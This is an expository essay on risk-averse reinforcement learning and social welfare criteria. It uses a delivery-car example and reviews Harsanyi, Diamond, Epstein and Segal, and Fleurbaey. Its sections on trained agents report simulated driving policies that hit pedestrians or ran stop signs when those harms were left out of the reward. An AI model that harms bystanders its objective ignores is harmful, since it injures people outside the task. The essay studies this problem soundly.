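# Applying risk aversion to the outcomes of everyone affected

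## Why caution about one return leaves other people unprotected

Risk aversion is a willingness to accept a lower average result in exchange for milder bad results. People show it when they buy insurance, and engineers build it into automated systems whose rare failures are expensive. In artificial intelligence, researchers usually apply the idea to a single quantity, the agent's own score. A smaller body of work, borrowing from welfare economics, applies it to the outcomes of everyone the agent's actions affect. The difference matters because the agent's score can stay high while someone whose losses it doesn't count suffers badly.

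### The agent, its return and its risk

An agent is a program, such as the software that drives a car, that acts repeatedly in some environment. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to every step. The agent's return is the sum of those numbers over one run. Many designers also discount later rewards, shrinking them a little before adding them up. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce.

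A policy can stay within its safety budget on average and still far exceed it in some runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a safety cost of zero in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but one run in ten costs four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming therefore measure the tail with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst given share of cases, which is 100 for the worst 10% of this policy's runs. When they tested five standard training algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

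CVaR is one member of a family. A risk measure is any rule that turns a probability distribution of outcomes into one number, and it may give bad outcomes extra weight. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, place the expected value at one end of the range and the worst case at the other, and they remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. CVaR covers the ground in between. For returns, where higher is better, Rojas and Lee (2024), in *Burning RED*, write it as

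CVaR(τ) = (1/τ) × the integral of q(u) for u from 0 to τ,

where τ is the share of bad cases and q(u) is the return that marks off the worst fraction u of runs. With a finite list of equally likely runs the recipe is simpler: sort the returns, keep the worst share τ, and take their mean. As *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes, a share of 100% gives back the ordinary expected value and a share of zero gives the worst case, so a smaller share means more caution. (For costs, the worst share lies at the high end of the list.)

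Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, take the usual approach of choosing the policy that minimizes the risk measure of the agent's own discounted total cost. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps that formulation, and *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) likewise maximizes the CVaR of the return. Applying the measure to the agent's own outcomes is natural for hedging a financial option, the application Davar and colleagues had in mind, because the money at risk belongs to the firm that runs the agent. On a public street, however, some of the people at risk have no connection with the firm.

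### Fast and Slow

Suppose a delivery car has 100 equally likely trips, and on five of them a bystander steps into the road. A policy named Fast keeps going. It returns 10 on every trip, but on those five it causes the bystander a loss of 200, which the reward function doesn't include. A policy named Slow drives more gently and returns 9 on the 95 ordinary trips. On the other five it stops and waits, so it returns only 7, and it harms nobody.

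Slow's expected return is (95 × 9 + 5 × 7) / 100 = 8.9, which is 1.1 less than Fast's. A designer who worries about rare disasters might switch from the expected return to CVaR and reduce, step by step, the share of worst outcomes it averages.

| Share of worst trips averaged | Fast | Slow | Fast's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected return) | 10 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
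| 10% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Each increase in caution about the return strengthens the case for Fast, the harmful policy. Slow's worst returns come from the trips on which it took care, so a measure that gives those trips more weight penalizes care more heavily, while Fast has no trips with bad returns.

A more sophisticated risk measure would not help. Majumdar and Pavone propose monotonicity as an axiom for any sensible measure. If one robot car does better than another in both sunny and rainy weather, the first car is not the riskier one. Fast earns more than Slow on all 100 trips, so every monotone measure, including CVaR, must rank Fast at least as high. Under another of their axioms, adding a fixed amount to every outcome shifts the measure by exactly that amount. Since Fast earns between 1 and 3 more than Slow on each trip, any measure that satisfies both axioms must give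 Fast a lead between 1 and 3. CVaR at 5% already gives it the maximum lead of 3.

Their list also includes law invariance, which means that two policies with the same distribution of results get the same number. A hypothetical policy might return 10 on every trip, as Fast does, but never touch the bystander. Any law-invariant measure of the return would give both policies the same number.

The 200 is an omitted harm, meaning one that doesn't affect the quantity the agent optimizes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. Its example was a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and probably knocks over a vase on the way. The example of Fast and Slow also shows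 that risk aversion, which sounds like a safeguard against such harms, can make an agent more likely to cause them.

Caution about one's own return can sometimes protect other people. A crash usually damages the car too, so the return falls on the same trips that harm the bystander. If each harm reduces Fast's return by *d*, Slow overtakes Fast on expected return once *d* exceeds 22, but on CVaR at 5% once *d* exceeds 3. A cautious agent can therefore behave well even when the penalty is tiny next to the bystander's loss of 200, which is a real argument for caution about one's own return. But this caution only gives more weight to a penalty already in the return, so it doesn't protect the bystander when *d* = 0.

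We also can't assume that designers set *d* high enough. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking spot. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. Those reward functions are old now, and one of them came from a racing game, but they show that designers can give too little weight even to a harm everybody knows about.

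### Trained agents and unpriced harms

Two driving studies from 2026 suggest what happens when the penalty for harming others is zero. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained three driving systems in the CARLA simulator after removing all penalties for collisions. Hitting a vehicle still ended the run, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle did not. During training, the three systems averaged about 476, 556 and 608 collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. At the end of training, between 27% and 34% of the latest runs still contained at least one such collision.

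The system with 608 such collisions was also the best of the three at avoiding other vehicles. Its reward included a score for how closely the scene matched a verbal description of safe driving, and Huang and colleagues attributed the failure to the description's wording, which was all about car accidents. The system with the fewest collisions got part of its reward from an AI model that judged risks to pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images. This fits the idea that agents take account of harms that affect their reward, directly or indirectly, although this system's collision count varied greatly between training runs. Huang and colleagues did not count the same collisions with the penalty restored, so the experiment does not show how many a penalty would have prevented.

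The second study has a milder omission, a penalty for driving over a stop line. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy in traffic made up of copies of itself. They penalized collisions but not driving over a stop line, because they wanted the car to stop only when it had to give way. They then watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. The policy stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the violations, the car had no other vehicle to deal with, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The sign itself had no visible effect, and the collision penalty alone would be expected to produce most of the protection that other drivers got.

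### Writing down everyone's outcome

The obvious fix is to record the bystander's outcome too. An outcome table does this with one row for each party and one column for each possible state of the world, meaning each way chance events can turn out. A party is any person or group whose outcome the agent's actions can change, including the agent's operator. Here, the return represents the operator's outcome. The states are the 100 trips, but these come in only two kinds, so two columns are enough.

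| Policy | Row | 95 ordinary trips | 5 trips with a bystander in the road | Expected value | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Operator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | Bystander | 0 | −200 | −10 | −200 |
| Fast | Sum of both | 10 | −190 | 0 | −190 |
| Slow | Operator | 9 | 7 | 8.9 | 7 |
| Slow | Bystander | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | Sum of both | 9 | 7 | 8.9 | 7 |

On the summed outcomes, Slow leads by 8.9 in expected value and by 197 on CVaR at 5%. This reverses both the earlier comparison and the effect of caution, which now strongly favours Slow, the policy that spares the bystander. The risk measure is the same as before, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in its input.

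Adding the two rows assumes that a point of return and a point of harm are worth the same, and somebody has to make that judgment. The table also doesn't protect anyone who has no row. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that a designer can usually patch a reward against any one failure after identifying it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

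If the rows are simply added up, the table does no more than subtract 200 from the reward. Keeping them separate lets a designer combine them in other ways, which is no longer possible once everything has been folded into one reward. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) make this case for objectives in general in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They argue that a single reward function leaves engineers guessing at trade-offs that other people should decide, and that it can make fair outcomes for several participants difficult or impossible to specify. It also makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain afterwards. If a robot smashes a vase, the explanation may be that swerving would have lowered its value estimate by 3.451. With separate objectives, the explanation could be that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by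 half a percentage point, which an owner can agree or disagree with.

A welfare function combines the outcomes of all parties into one number. The most familiar one is the sum. Another is the minimum, which judges a situation by its worst-off party, and many others lie between these two. When outcomes also depend on chance, the designer has to decide whether to combine across parties first or across the possible outcomes first.

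Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who cares about both cost and comfort. The commuter may want the two to balance on average over many trips or within every single trip, and these goals require different methods. Replacing cost and comfort with people gives the distinction that economists draw between ex ante and ex post criteria.

An ex ante criterion first evaluates each party's prospects over all states and then combines the results across parties. With W for the welfare function, E for the average over states and x₁ to xₙ for the parties' outcomes, it computes W(E[x₁], …, E[xₙ]). An ex post criterion first combines the parties' outcomes within each state and then averages over states, which gives E[W(x₁, …, xₙ)]. A risk measure can replace the average in either formula. The ex ante order gives weight to each party's chances, while the ex post order gives weight to how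 the parties end up relative to one another. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a fair chance is worth anything to the person who loses.

If W is a plain sum and the designer uses plain averages, adding across parties and then averaging across states gives the same result as averaging first. With other welfare functions, the order can change the result. Fast and Slow don't illustrate this well. Under the minimum, for instance, Fast scores −10 in either order. The lower of the two expected values is −10, and the lower outcome on each trip is 0 or −200, which also averages to −10. The two scores match because the bystander does worse than the operator on every trip.

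A case in which luck can decide who does better is more revealing. Suppose the outcomes for two people, Ann and Bob, depend on the toss of a fair coin, and the agent must choose among four prospects. The numbers are outcomes on a scale common to both people, and higher is better.

| Prospect | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ann | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed | Bob | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | Ann | 4 | 0 |
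| Coin | Bob | 0 | 4 |
| Shared | Ann | 4 | 0 |
| Shared | Bob | 4 | 0 |
| Safe | Ann | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Safe | Bob | 1.8 | 1.8 |

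## Whether a fair chance counts: Diamond's objection and the replies

Fixed and Coin both end with one person at 4 and the other at 0. The only difference is that Coin gives Bob a chance at the 4. Scholars have argued about the value of that chance since 1967, when the economist Peter Diamond used a similar pair of options to attack a theorem that John Harsanyi had published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

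Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that a few modest conditions commit us to judging policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The options in his theorem are lotteries, which assign probabilities to social outcomes. Each social outcome describes how everybody fares.

Mongin and Pivato give the modern form of the conditions in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so we can assign utilities to outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The preferences of society, or of an observer who judges on its behalf, satisfy the same axioms. The last condition is the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If at least one person prefers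 the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

Given these conditions, social welfare takes the form

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where p is a lottery, Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility from it, the weights aᵢ are positive and b is a constant.

The reasoning behind the formula is short. By the first part of the Pareto principle, two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility are equally good for society. Social welfare therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities, and we can write it as F(u₁, …, uₙ). Now take two lotteries with utility lists u and v, and use a random device to choose the first with probability α and the second otherwise. Everyone's expected utility from this mixture is the matching average, αu + (1 − α)v. Since society also follows expected utility theory, its welfare from the mixture is the same average of its welfare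 from the two lotteries:

F(αu + (1 − α)v) = αF(u) + (1 − α)F(v).

Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this equation for every mixture. The second part of the Pareto principle then lets us choose positive weights.

Mongin (1994) counted the theorem among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective ones. However, the theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal, and they change if we rescale someone's utility.

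Amartya Sen also doubted that the sum measured welfare. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500. Then U(1,000) − U(500) is larger than U(500) − U(0). Under the axioms, this means only that the person would take the gamble, not that the second $500 brings them more satisfaction than the first. Cubing the utility of every lottery would leave the ranking of the lotteries unchanged but alter the gaps between their utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defended the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and assuming that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Mongin and Pivato add that Sen's argument shows only that these utilities might fail to measure welfare, and that some critics wrongly concluded that they do fail.

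We can set this dispute aside in the example of Ann and Bob because we stipulated that their outcomes are on a common scale. Diamond's objection needs such a scale because, as Sen pointed out, it has force only if we can compare how well off the two people are.

### Why the sum cannot favour Coin

With equal weights, the sum is 4 under both Fixed and Coin, whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two prospects equally. Diamond thought that society should choose Coin because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Robert Strotz had published similar examples some years earlier, but Diamond was the one who used such an example against Harsanyi.

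At least one judge has shared Diamond's reaction. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, since only a method like that puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. He added that lots guard against partiality. This is a separate reason, because a lottery might be worth holding when we don't trust whoever would otherwise choose, even if a chance has no value in itself. It doesn't apply to Diamond's example, where nobody is corrupt.

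The axiom that Diamond rejected is independence, applied to society's preferences. For any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α above zero, independence requires that

society prefers p to q if and only if it prefers αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

In other words, a component that two lotteries share shouldn't affect how we rank them. The sure-thing principle applies the same idea to states of the world. When we compare two options, it lets us ignore any state in which they have the same result.

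Fixed and Coin give the same result on heads, 4 for Ann and 0 for Bob, so we can ignore heads. On tails, Fixed gives 4 to Ann and Coin gives 4 to Bob. A society that treats the two people alike is indifferent between these results, so it must be indifferent between Fixed and Coin. To prefer Coin, we must let what would have happened on heads affect how we judge tails. Diamond was willing to do that. But the preference is harder to defend than it looks, because it violates dominance as well as independence, and dominance is the weaker principle.

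### Harsanyi's answer

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should meet the same standard of rationality as individuals. Sen answered that this begged the question. Diamond's example tests whether independence belongs to that standard, so we can't use the standard to dismiss the example.

Harsanyi also suggested that a "great lottery of life" had already taken place before Ann and Bob were born, and that either of them might have turned out to be the favoured person. On this view, if chances matter, both have already had theirs, and an official coin toss adds nothing.

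Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, examined this argument using another of Harsanyi's ideas, an observer who doesn't know which member of society she will be. If she is equally likely to be Ann or Bob, she has a 1/2 chance of getting 4 under Fixed, because she gets it if she is Ann. Under Coin she gets 4 if she is Ann and the coin lands heads, or if she is Bob and it lands tails. Each of these has a probability of 1/4, so her chance is again 1/2. If only her total chance matters, the two prospects are equally good.

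Grant and colleagues separate the observer's uncertainty about who she will be, which they call accidents of birth, from the risks that a person faces while alive, which they call life chances. They keep independence for each kind of lottery but drop Harsanyi's assumption that the two are interchangeable. The observer's welfare then becomes

V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where zᵢ is her probability of being person i and φᵢ is an increasing function that may be curved. With a square root for each φ, Fixed scores ½√4 + ½√0 = 1, while Coin scores ½√2 + ½√2, or about 1.41. They proved that the functions are concave, as the square root is, exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth. If she is indifferent between them, we are back at Harsanyi's sum.

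This shows where the disagreement lies but doesn't settle it. Someone who thinks that luck at birth already gave Bob the chance that fairness requires can keep the sum. Eyal goes further than Harsanyi. *Against Fair Chances* denies that fairness applies directly to prospects and risks, and holds that making prospects equal has no value in itself.

### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

We could also keep the sum but include fairness in the description of what people end up with, as the philosopher John Broome suggested. If unfair treatment harms Bob and lowers his outcome by 1, he gets −1 under Fixed. The total falls to 3, and Coin wins with 4. Preferring Coin then doesn't violate Independence either. On heads, Ann now gets her 4 through favouritism under Fixed and through a fair toss under Coin, so the two prospects no longer share a result that we could ignore.

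The economist Peter Hammond supports a similar treatment in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019). He argues that if rights benefit the people who have them, a suitable measure of well-being should already include those rights, and he would handle equity the same way.

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, notes a problem with describing the outcomes, one that Broome himself had pointed out. Whether Bob suffers an unfairness on heads may depend on what he would have got on tails. Expected utility theory normally lets us combine any outcomes into a prospect, so we should be able to construct one in which "Ann wins a fair toss" is the result on both heads and tails. But a toss that Ann wins either way isn't fair, so some of the prospects that the axioms call for are impossible.

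The reply also needs an account of how much unfairness each prospect contains. Without one, anybody could defend any preference by inventing a suitable harm. For Broome, fairness means treating equal claims equally. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is perfect when all the candidates get the same quantity of the good, even if they get "none at all". By that standard, leaving both Ann and Bob with nothing would be perfectly fair, but Coin would not be, because it gives them unequal amounts despite their equal claims. The reply can favour Coin over Fixed only if an equal chance removes part of the unfairness. For example, if losing carries a harm of 1 under Fixed and 0.3 under Coin, the totals are 3 and 3.7. These totals match Diamond's judgment because the two harms were chosen to fit it.

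### Judging procedures instead of allocations

Karni thinks that Harsanyi's theorem is sound but that people have applied it to the wrong objects. A complete description of society includes how an allocation came about, so he treats procedures, such as "toss a coin" and "give it to Ann", as the basic social outcomes. The theorem then applies to lotteries over procedures and still yields a weighted sum of utilities. But it does not require a person's utility from a coin toss to be the average of their utilities from winning and losing outright.

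Let α be the probability that a procedure gives an indivisible good to Ann rather than Bob. In Karni's example, Ann's utility is √α and Bob's is √(1 − α). Their total utility is 1 if either person gets the good for certain, and it peaks at about 1.41 when α is one half. Each of them would still prefer a bigger chance, and Karni interprets the curvature of their utility functions as their sense of fairness.

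Karni's reply depends on distinguishing a fair toss from favouritism towards someone picked at random, although Ann and Bob have the same final probabilities in both. He illustrates the difference with a story he credits to the economist Mark Machina. A mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in front of the children, or toss it in another room and announce only who gets the ticket. Karni finds it conceivable that she would prefer the open toss. In the formal version, people choose between lotteries over procedures from behind a "veil of amnesia", knowing they will later remember the procedure but forget the lottery that selected it.

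Karni also proposes a test in which three patients with equal claims need the only available kidney. One lottery gives them chances of 40%, 60% and 0%, and another gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. The first patient has the same chance in both. Epstein and Segal's approach assumes that individuals follow expected utility and leaves fairness to society, so that patient should be indifferent. Karni's approach allows the patient to prefer the second lottery because it treats the other two more fairly.

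But if people lack this sense of fairness, Coin loses its advantage. Suppose Ann's utility is α and Bob's is 1 − α. The total is then 1 for every procedure, including favouritism. Karni would accept this, because he thinks that most moral values belong in people's own preferences and that the social welfare function should only combine those preferences. But Diamond's complaint was about what society owes Bob, which needn't depend on whether Ann and Bob care about fairness.

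### When half a chance is worth more than half

Utilities for chances may also be curved for a reason unrelated to fairness: people may simply value an even chance of a prize at more than half the prize's value. If Ann and Bob each think that an even chance of 4 is as good as a sure 2.5, the values of their prospects add up to 5 for Coin and 4 for Fixed. A planner who cares only about the total therefore prefers Coin, as Diamond does. This approach gives up expected utility for individuals, as Edi Karni and Zvi Safra did in work that Grant and colleagues cite, and society's preferences then depart from expected utility too.

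The same freedom can produce the opposite result. Some theories represent caution by shrinking the probability of a gain before multiplying, for instance by squaring it. An even chance of 4 is then worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 to each person. Coin totals 2, while giving the 4 to Ann or Bob outright totals 4, so a planner who maximizes the total should give it outright. Ann and Bob's caution thus counts against the fair lottery. This way of reconciling a sum with Diamond's judgment works only if the values they place on the even chance add up to more than 4.

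### Epstein and Segal's welfare function

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal agree with Diamond and replace independence for society with two weaker axioms, while keeping the Pareto principle and expected utility for individuals. Under mixture symmetry, if society is indifferent between two options, it doesn't matter which gets a probability of 1/3 and which gets 2/3. Under randomization preference, if society is indifferent between two options but some people strictly prefer one and some the other, a 50-50 lottery between them is better than either. In Ann and Bob's case, the two axioms together imply that a fair coin is better than any biased one.

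Epstein and Segal proved that, with the Pareto principle and a technical continuity condition, these axioms require social welfare to be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, or an equivalent rescaling of one. It must rise with each person's utility. It must also be strictly quasi-concave, which means that averaging two different but equally good lists of utilities gives a better list. Their example for two people, treated symmetrically and with positive utilities, is

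W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 the formula would be the square of the total, which ranks options as Harsanyi's sum does. A lower λ means more concern for equality. Applied to the four prospects with λ = ½, and extended to include utilities of zero, the function gives these scores:

| Prospect | Expected outcomes (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
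| Fixed | 4, 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Coin | 2, 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Shared | 2, 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Safe | 1.8, 1.8 | 3.6 | 9.72 |

Coin now beats Fixed, as Diamond wanted. Safe also beats Fixed despite its smaller total, but this reverses once λ exceeds about 0.68. Coin and Shared tie because the function depends only on each person's expected outcome, even though Coin always leaves somebody with nothing and Shared always leaves the two people equal.

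Mongin and Pivato point out that Sen's doubt about the meaning of these utilities applies here as much as to Harsanyi. If anything, the quadratic function requires a more informative utility scale, since squaring and multiplying utilities makes sense only if we know where zero is.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose society chooses Coin and the coin lands heads, so Ann has won. Society could now give her the 4 or toss again. Under the simplest quadratic function, the product of the two expected outcomes, giving Ann the 4 scores 4 × 0 = 0 and another toss scores 2 × 2 = 4. The same reasoning favors another toss after every result, so nobody ever gets anything. The term "timing effect", which Roger Myerson used in the title of a 1981 article on utilitarianism and egalitarianism, fits this case because the best choice depends on whether society decides before or after the coin lands. Harsanyi's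 sum avoids the problem because it is 4 at both times.

In the interview with Mongin, Hammond recalls his unease that an efficient plan with equal prospects would rarely lead to equal results. In 1980 he realized that an argument he had made about sequences of riskless decisions would imply the independence axiom once he added chance events. His 1983 paper concluded that a society that wants to stick to its plans has to judge final outcomes, which is the ex post approach. The argument relies on consequentialism, meaning that a choice may depend only on what can still happen.

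Epstein and Segal reject that restriction. They argue that once Ann has won a fair toss, she and Bob no longer have equal claims. In their model, society judges each remaining option by how good the whole plan would have been with that option in it, including the branch that didn't happen. After heads, that branch is the one that would have given Bob 4. If society now gives Ann x and Bob y, the whole plan had expected outcomes of x/2 and (4 + y)/2, whose product is x(4 + y)/4. Giving Ann the 4 scores 4, while a second toss, with x = y = 2, scores 3, so society keeps the result of the first toss.

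This works by changing the weights. Multiplied by four, the new function is xy + 4x, which has an extra term in Ann's favour. In general, people who would have done better if the lottery had gone the other way count for less afterwards. Epstein and Segal give an example with one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The best plan under the product is to toss for health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss the winner has 12 and the loser has 2. If society then applied the original product, it would give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. Under the updated function, u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, the original plan scores 172 and the transfer scores 156.

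The loser therefore gets neither the health nor the extra money, because they had a chance, even though they lost. That is defensible if having had a chance counts as really receiving something. Critics of fair chances would say it shows how little such a chance is worth.

Epstein and Segal use the same device to answer Harsanyi's lottery of life. In this example, organ transplants are free and completely safe, and society could draw lots to force a healthy person to exchange organs with a patient whose organ has failed. Harsanyi's sum gives no reason to object, because one person is ill either way. With updated weights, society should leave things as they are, since nature has already drawn the lots. But the theory doesn't specify when history begins, and the verdict can depend on the starting point. Epstein and Segal consider two people who differ only in eye colour, one of whom must go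 to war. A rule that always drafts the green-eyed one could count as random if the history starts before birth, when either might have had green eyes. If it starts today, the rule is biased and a fair lottery is better.

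## Criteria that judge the final distribution of outcomes

Epstein and Segal's quadratic function gives Coin a score of 12 and Safe 9.72. We can also use it to score what people end up with. If the coin lands heads, Coin leaves Ann with 4 and Bob with 0, which scores 8. If it lands tails, Bob gets the 4 and Ann gets 0, which also scores 8. Safe leaves each of them with 1.8 either way, which still scores 9.72. So the function ranks Coin above Safe before the toss, but Coin's result below Safe's however the coin lands.

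Other ex ante criteria have the same problem. Ann and Bob both expect 2 from Coin and 1.8 from Safe, so any criterion that rises with everyone's expected outcome must rank Coin higher. Yet a judge who dislikes inequality may well think that 1.8 each is better than 4 for one person and nothing for the other. Holding both views violates dominance, because Coin then ranks higher even though its result is worse in every state.

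*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) describes the same conflict on a larger scale. Suppose that climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either result would be a much worse distribution of well-being than no climate change. But if everyone's possible gains balance their possible losses, nobody's expected outcome falls. An ex ante criterion therefore counts the change as harmless, even though it counts both possible results as disasters.

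Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who ranks final distributions as we do and knows which state is the true one. We would do well to follow this adviser. When one option has the better result in every state, we know the adviser would recommend it, even if we don't know the true state ourselves.

### Averaging social welfare over states

An ex post criterion avoids the conflict because it judges the distribution in each state and then averages those judgments. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) argues for this approach with an example of two policies affecting Janet and John. The policy called Uncertain gives 900 units of well-being to one of them, with equal chances for each, and nothing to the other. The policy called Certain gives 400 to both. Since Janet and John each expect 450 from Uncertain, an ex ante criterion favours it however strongly we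 dislike inequality. An ex post criterion may favour Certain. For example, if both people start at zero and welfare is the average of the square roots of their outcomes, Certain scores 20 and Uncertain scores 15.

Their main argument for the second answer rests on the sure-thing principle. Averaging welfare over states satisfies the principle because each state adds its own term to the total. An ex ante criterion violates it because whether moving a unit from Ann to Bob on heads is an improvement depends on who has the higher expected outcome, and therefore on what they would get on tails. Defenders of the ex ante approach can't simply reject the principle, since they rely on it to calculate each person's expected outcome. They have to explain why it applies to individuals but not to society.

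Diamond's explanation was that society also cares about fair treatment. Adler and Sanchirico answer that equal chances and fair treatment coincide only by luck. In their example, adapted from Broome, an official gives a prize to whichever of two people turns out to have less Jewish ancestry. If nobody knows yet who that is, the two may have equal chances even though the procedure is unfair.

Adler and Sanchirico also consider a version of the endless coin toss problem in which each new toss uses up some of what is being given away. Suppose there are 100 units, each new toss uses up one, and welfare is the total minus half the gap between the two people. After the first toss, stopping gives the winner 100 and the loser nothing, for a welfare of 50. Tossing again gives each person an expected 49.5, for a welfare of 99. A planner who follows the ex ante criterion will keep tossing until only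 2 units remain. Epstein and Segal's updated weights could prevent this, but they violate the sure-thing principle.

The ex post approach also has a drawback, since it sometimes rejects what everybody prefers. Adler and Sanchirico prove that this happens with every continuous welfare function that favours equality. In a prospect like Coin, people swap places between equally likely states. Giving everyone the average, which is 2 in Coin, makes the distribution more equal in every state, so ex post welfare rises. Some of that rise remains if everyone then loses a small enough amount, such as the 0.2 that Safe takes from each person. Ann and Bob both expect less from Safe than from Coin, but an ex post criterion with square roots ranks Safe higher. Adler and Sanchirico don't find this troubling, because each person considers only their own outcome, while the planner also considers the gap between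 them.

That defence doesn't work for Shared, which always leaves Ann and Bob equal. With square roots, Safe scores √1.8, or about 1.34, and Shared scores ½√4 + ½√0 = 1. The planner therefore chooses Safe even though Ann and Bob both expect more from Shared. The curve that penalizes differences between people also penalizes differences between states, so the planner is more cautious than the people who bear the risk.

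Adler and Sanchirico suggest that some readers will accept this as justified paternalism. Readers who don't can weight outcomes by rank, for instance three quarters for the lower outcome and one quarter for the higher. When two people have the same outcome, their weighted average equals that outcome, so Shared scores 2 and beats Safe.

### From three axioms to one formula

Fleurbaey looked for every criterion that avoids both problems. He assumed that a person's expected outcome correctly measures their interest in a risky prospect, and he started from three axioms. The first is dominance. The second, Pareto for equal risk, applies to prospects that leave everyone equal in every state. It requires that one such prospect be better than another if everyone's expected outcome is higher. He argues that a population facing such a prospect resembles a single person taking a risk. Some people resist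 this axiom because they especially want to avoid many deaths at once. The third, Pareto without risk, requires that when outcomes are certain, one distribution be better than another if it gives everyone more.

The proof begins with the distribution in a single state, such as 4 for Ann and 0 for Bob. By Pareto without risk, this is worse than 5 each and better than −1 each, so the ranking must switch somewhere as we raise the equal amount from −1 to 5. Only one equal amount can be exactly as good as 4 and 0. If 1 each and 1.1 each both were, they would be as good as each other, but Pareto without risk ranks 1.1 each higher. This amount is the equally distributed equivalent, and it depends on how much we dislike inequality. With square roots, it is (½√4 + ½√0)² = 1.

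The next step is to replace the outcomes in each state with their equally distributed equivalent. Coin becomes a prospect that gives each person 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while Shared stays the same. By dominance, each new prospect is as good as the one it replaces, because its result is as good in every state.

The new prospects contain no inequality, so Pareto for equal risk ranks them by their expected amounts. The original prospects must have the same ranking. (Fleurbaey's proof allows for a ranking that isn't continuous, where the switching point may be slightly better or worse than the original distribution. He lowers the equal amounts of the better prospect by a tiny ε and raises those of the other by ε, which leaves their order unchanged.)

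The result is the expected equally distributed equivalent,

V = π₁e₁ + … + πₘeₘ,

where πₛ is the probability of state s and eₛ is the equally distributed equivalent of the outcomes in that state. With square roots and n people, e is ((√x₁ + … + √xₙ)/n)². The table compares it with the two earlier approaches, using square roots throughout.

| Prospect | Ex ante: equally distributed equivalent of expected outcomes | Ex post: expected average of square roots | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
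|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 1.8 | 1.34 | 1.8 |

Only the last column ranks Shared above Safe and Safe above Coin. It differs from the middle column only in squaring the average within each state before averaging over states. This removes the extra caution about chance but keeps the aversion to inequality.

The theorem doesn't require aversion to inequality, since the plain average and the minimum both satisfy the axioms. It also doesn't assume that society follows expected utility theory, since the average over states comes from Pareto for equal risk. *Equally-distributed equivalent utility, ex post egalitarianism and utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2012) later derived criteria of the same form from Harsanyi's idea of an impartial observer.

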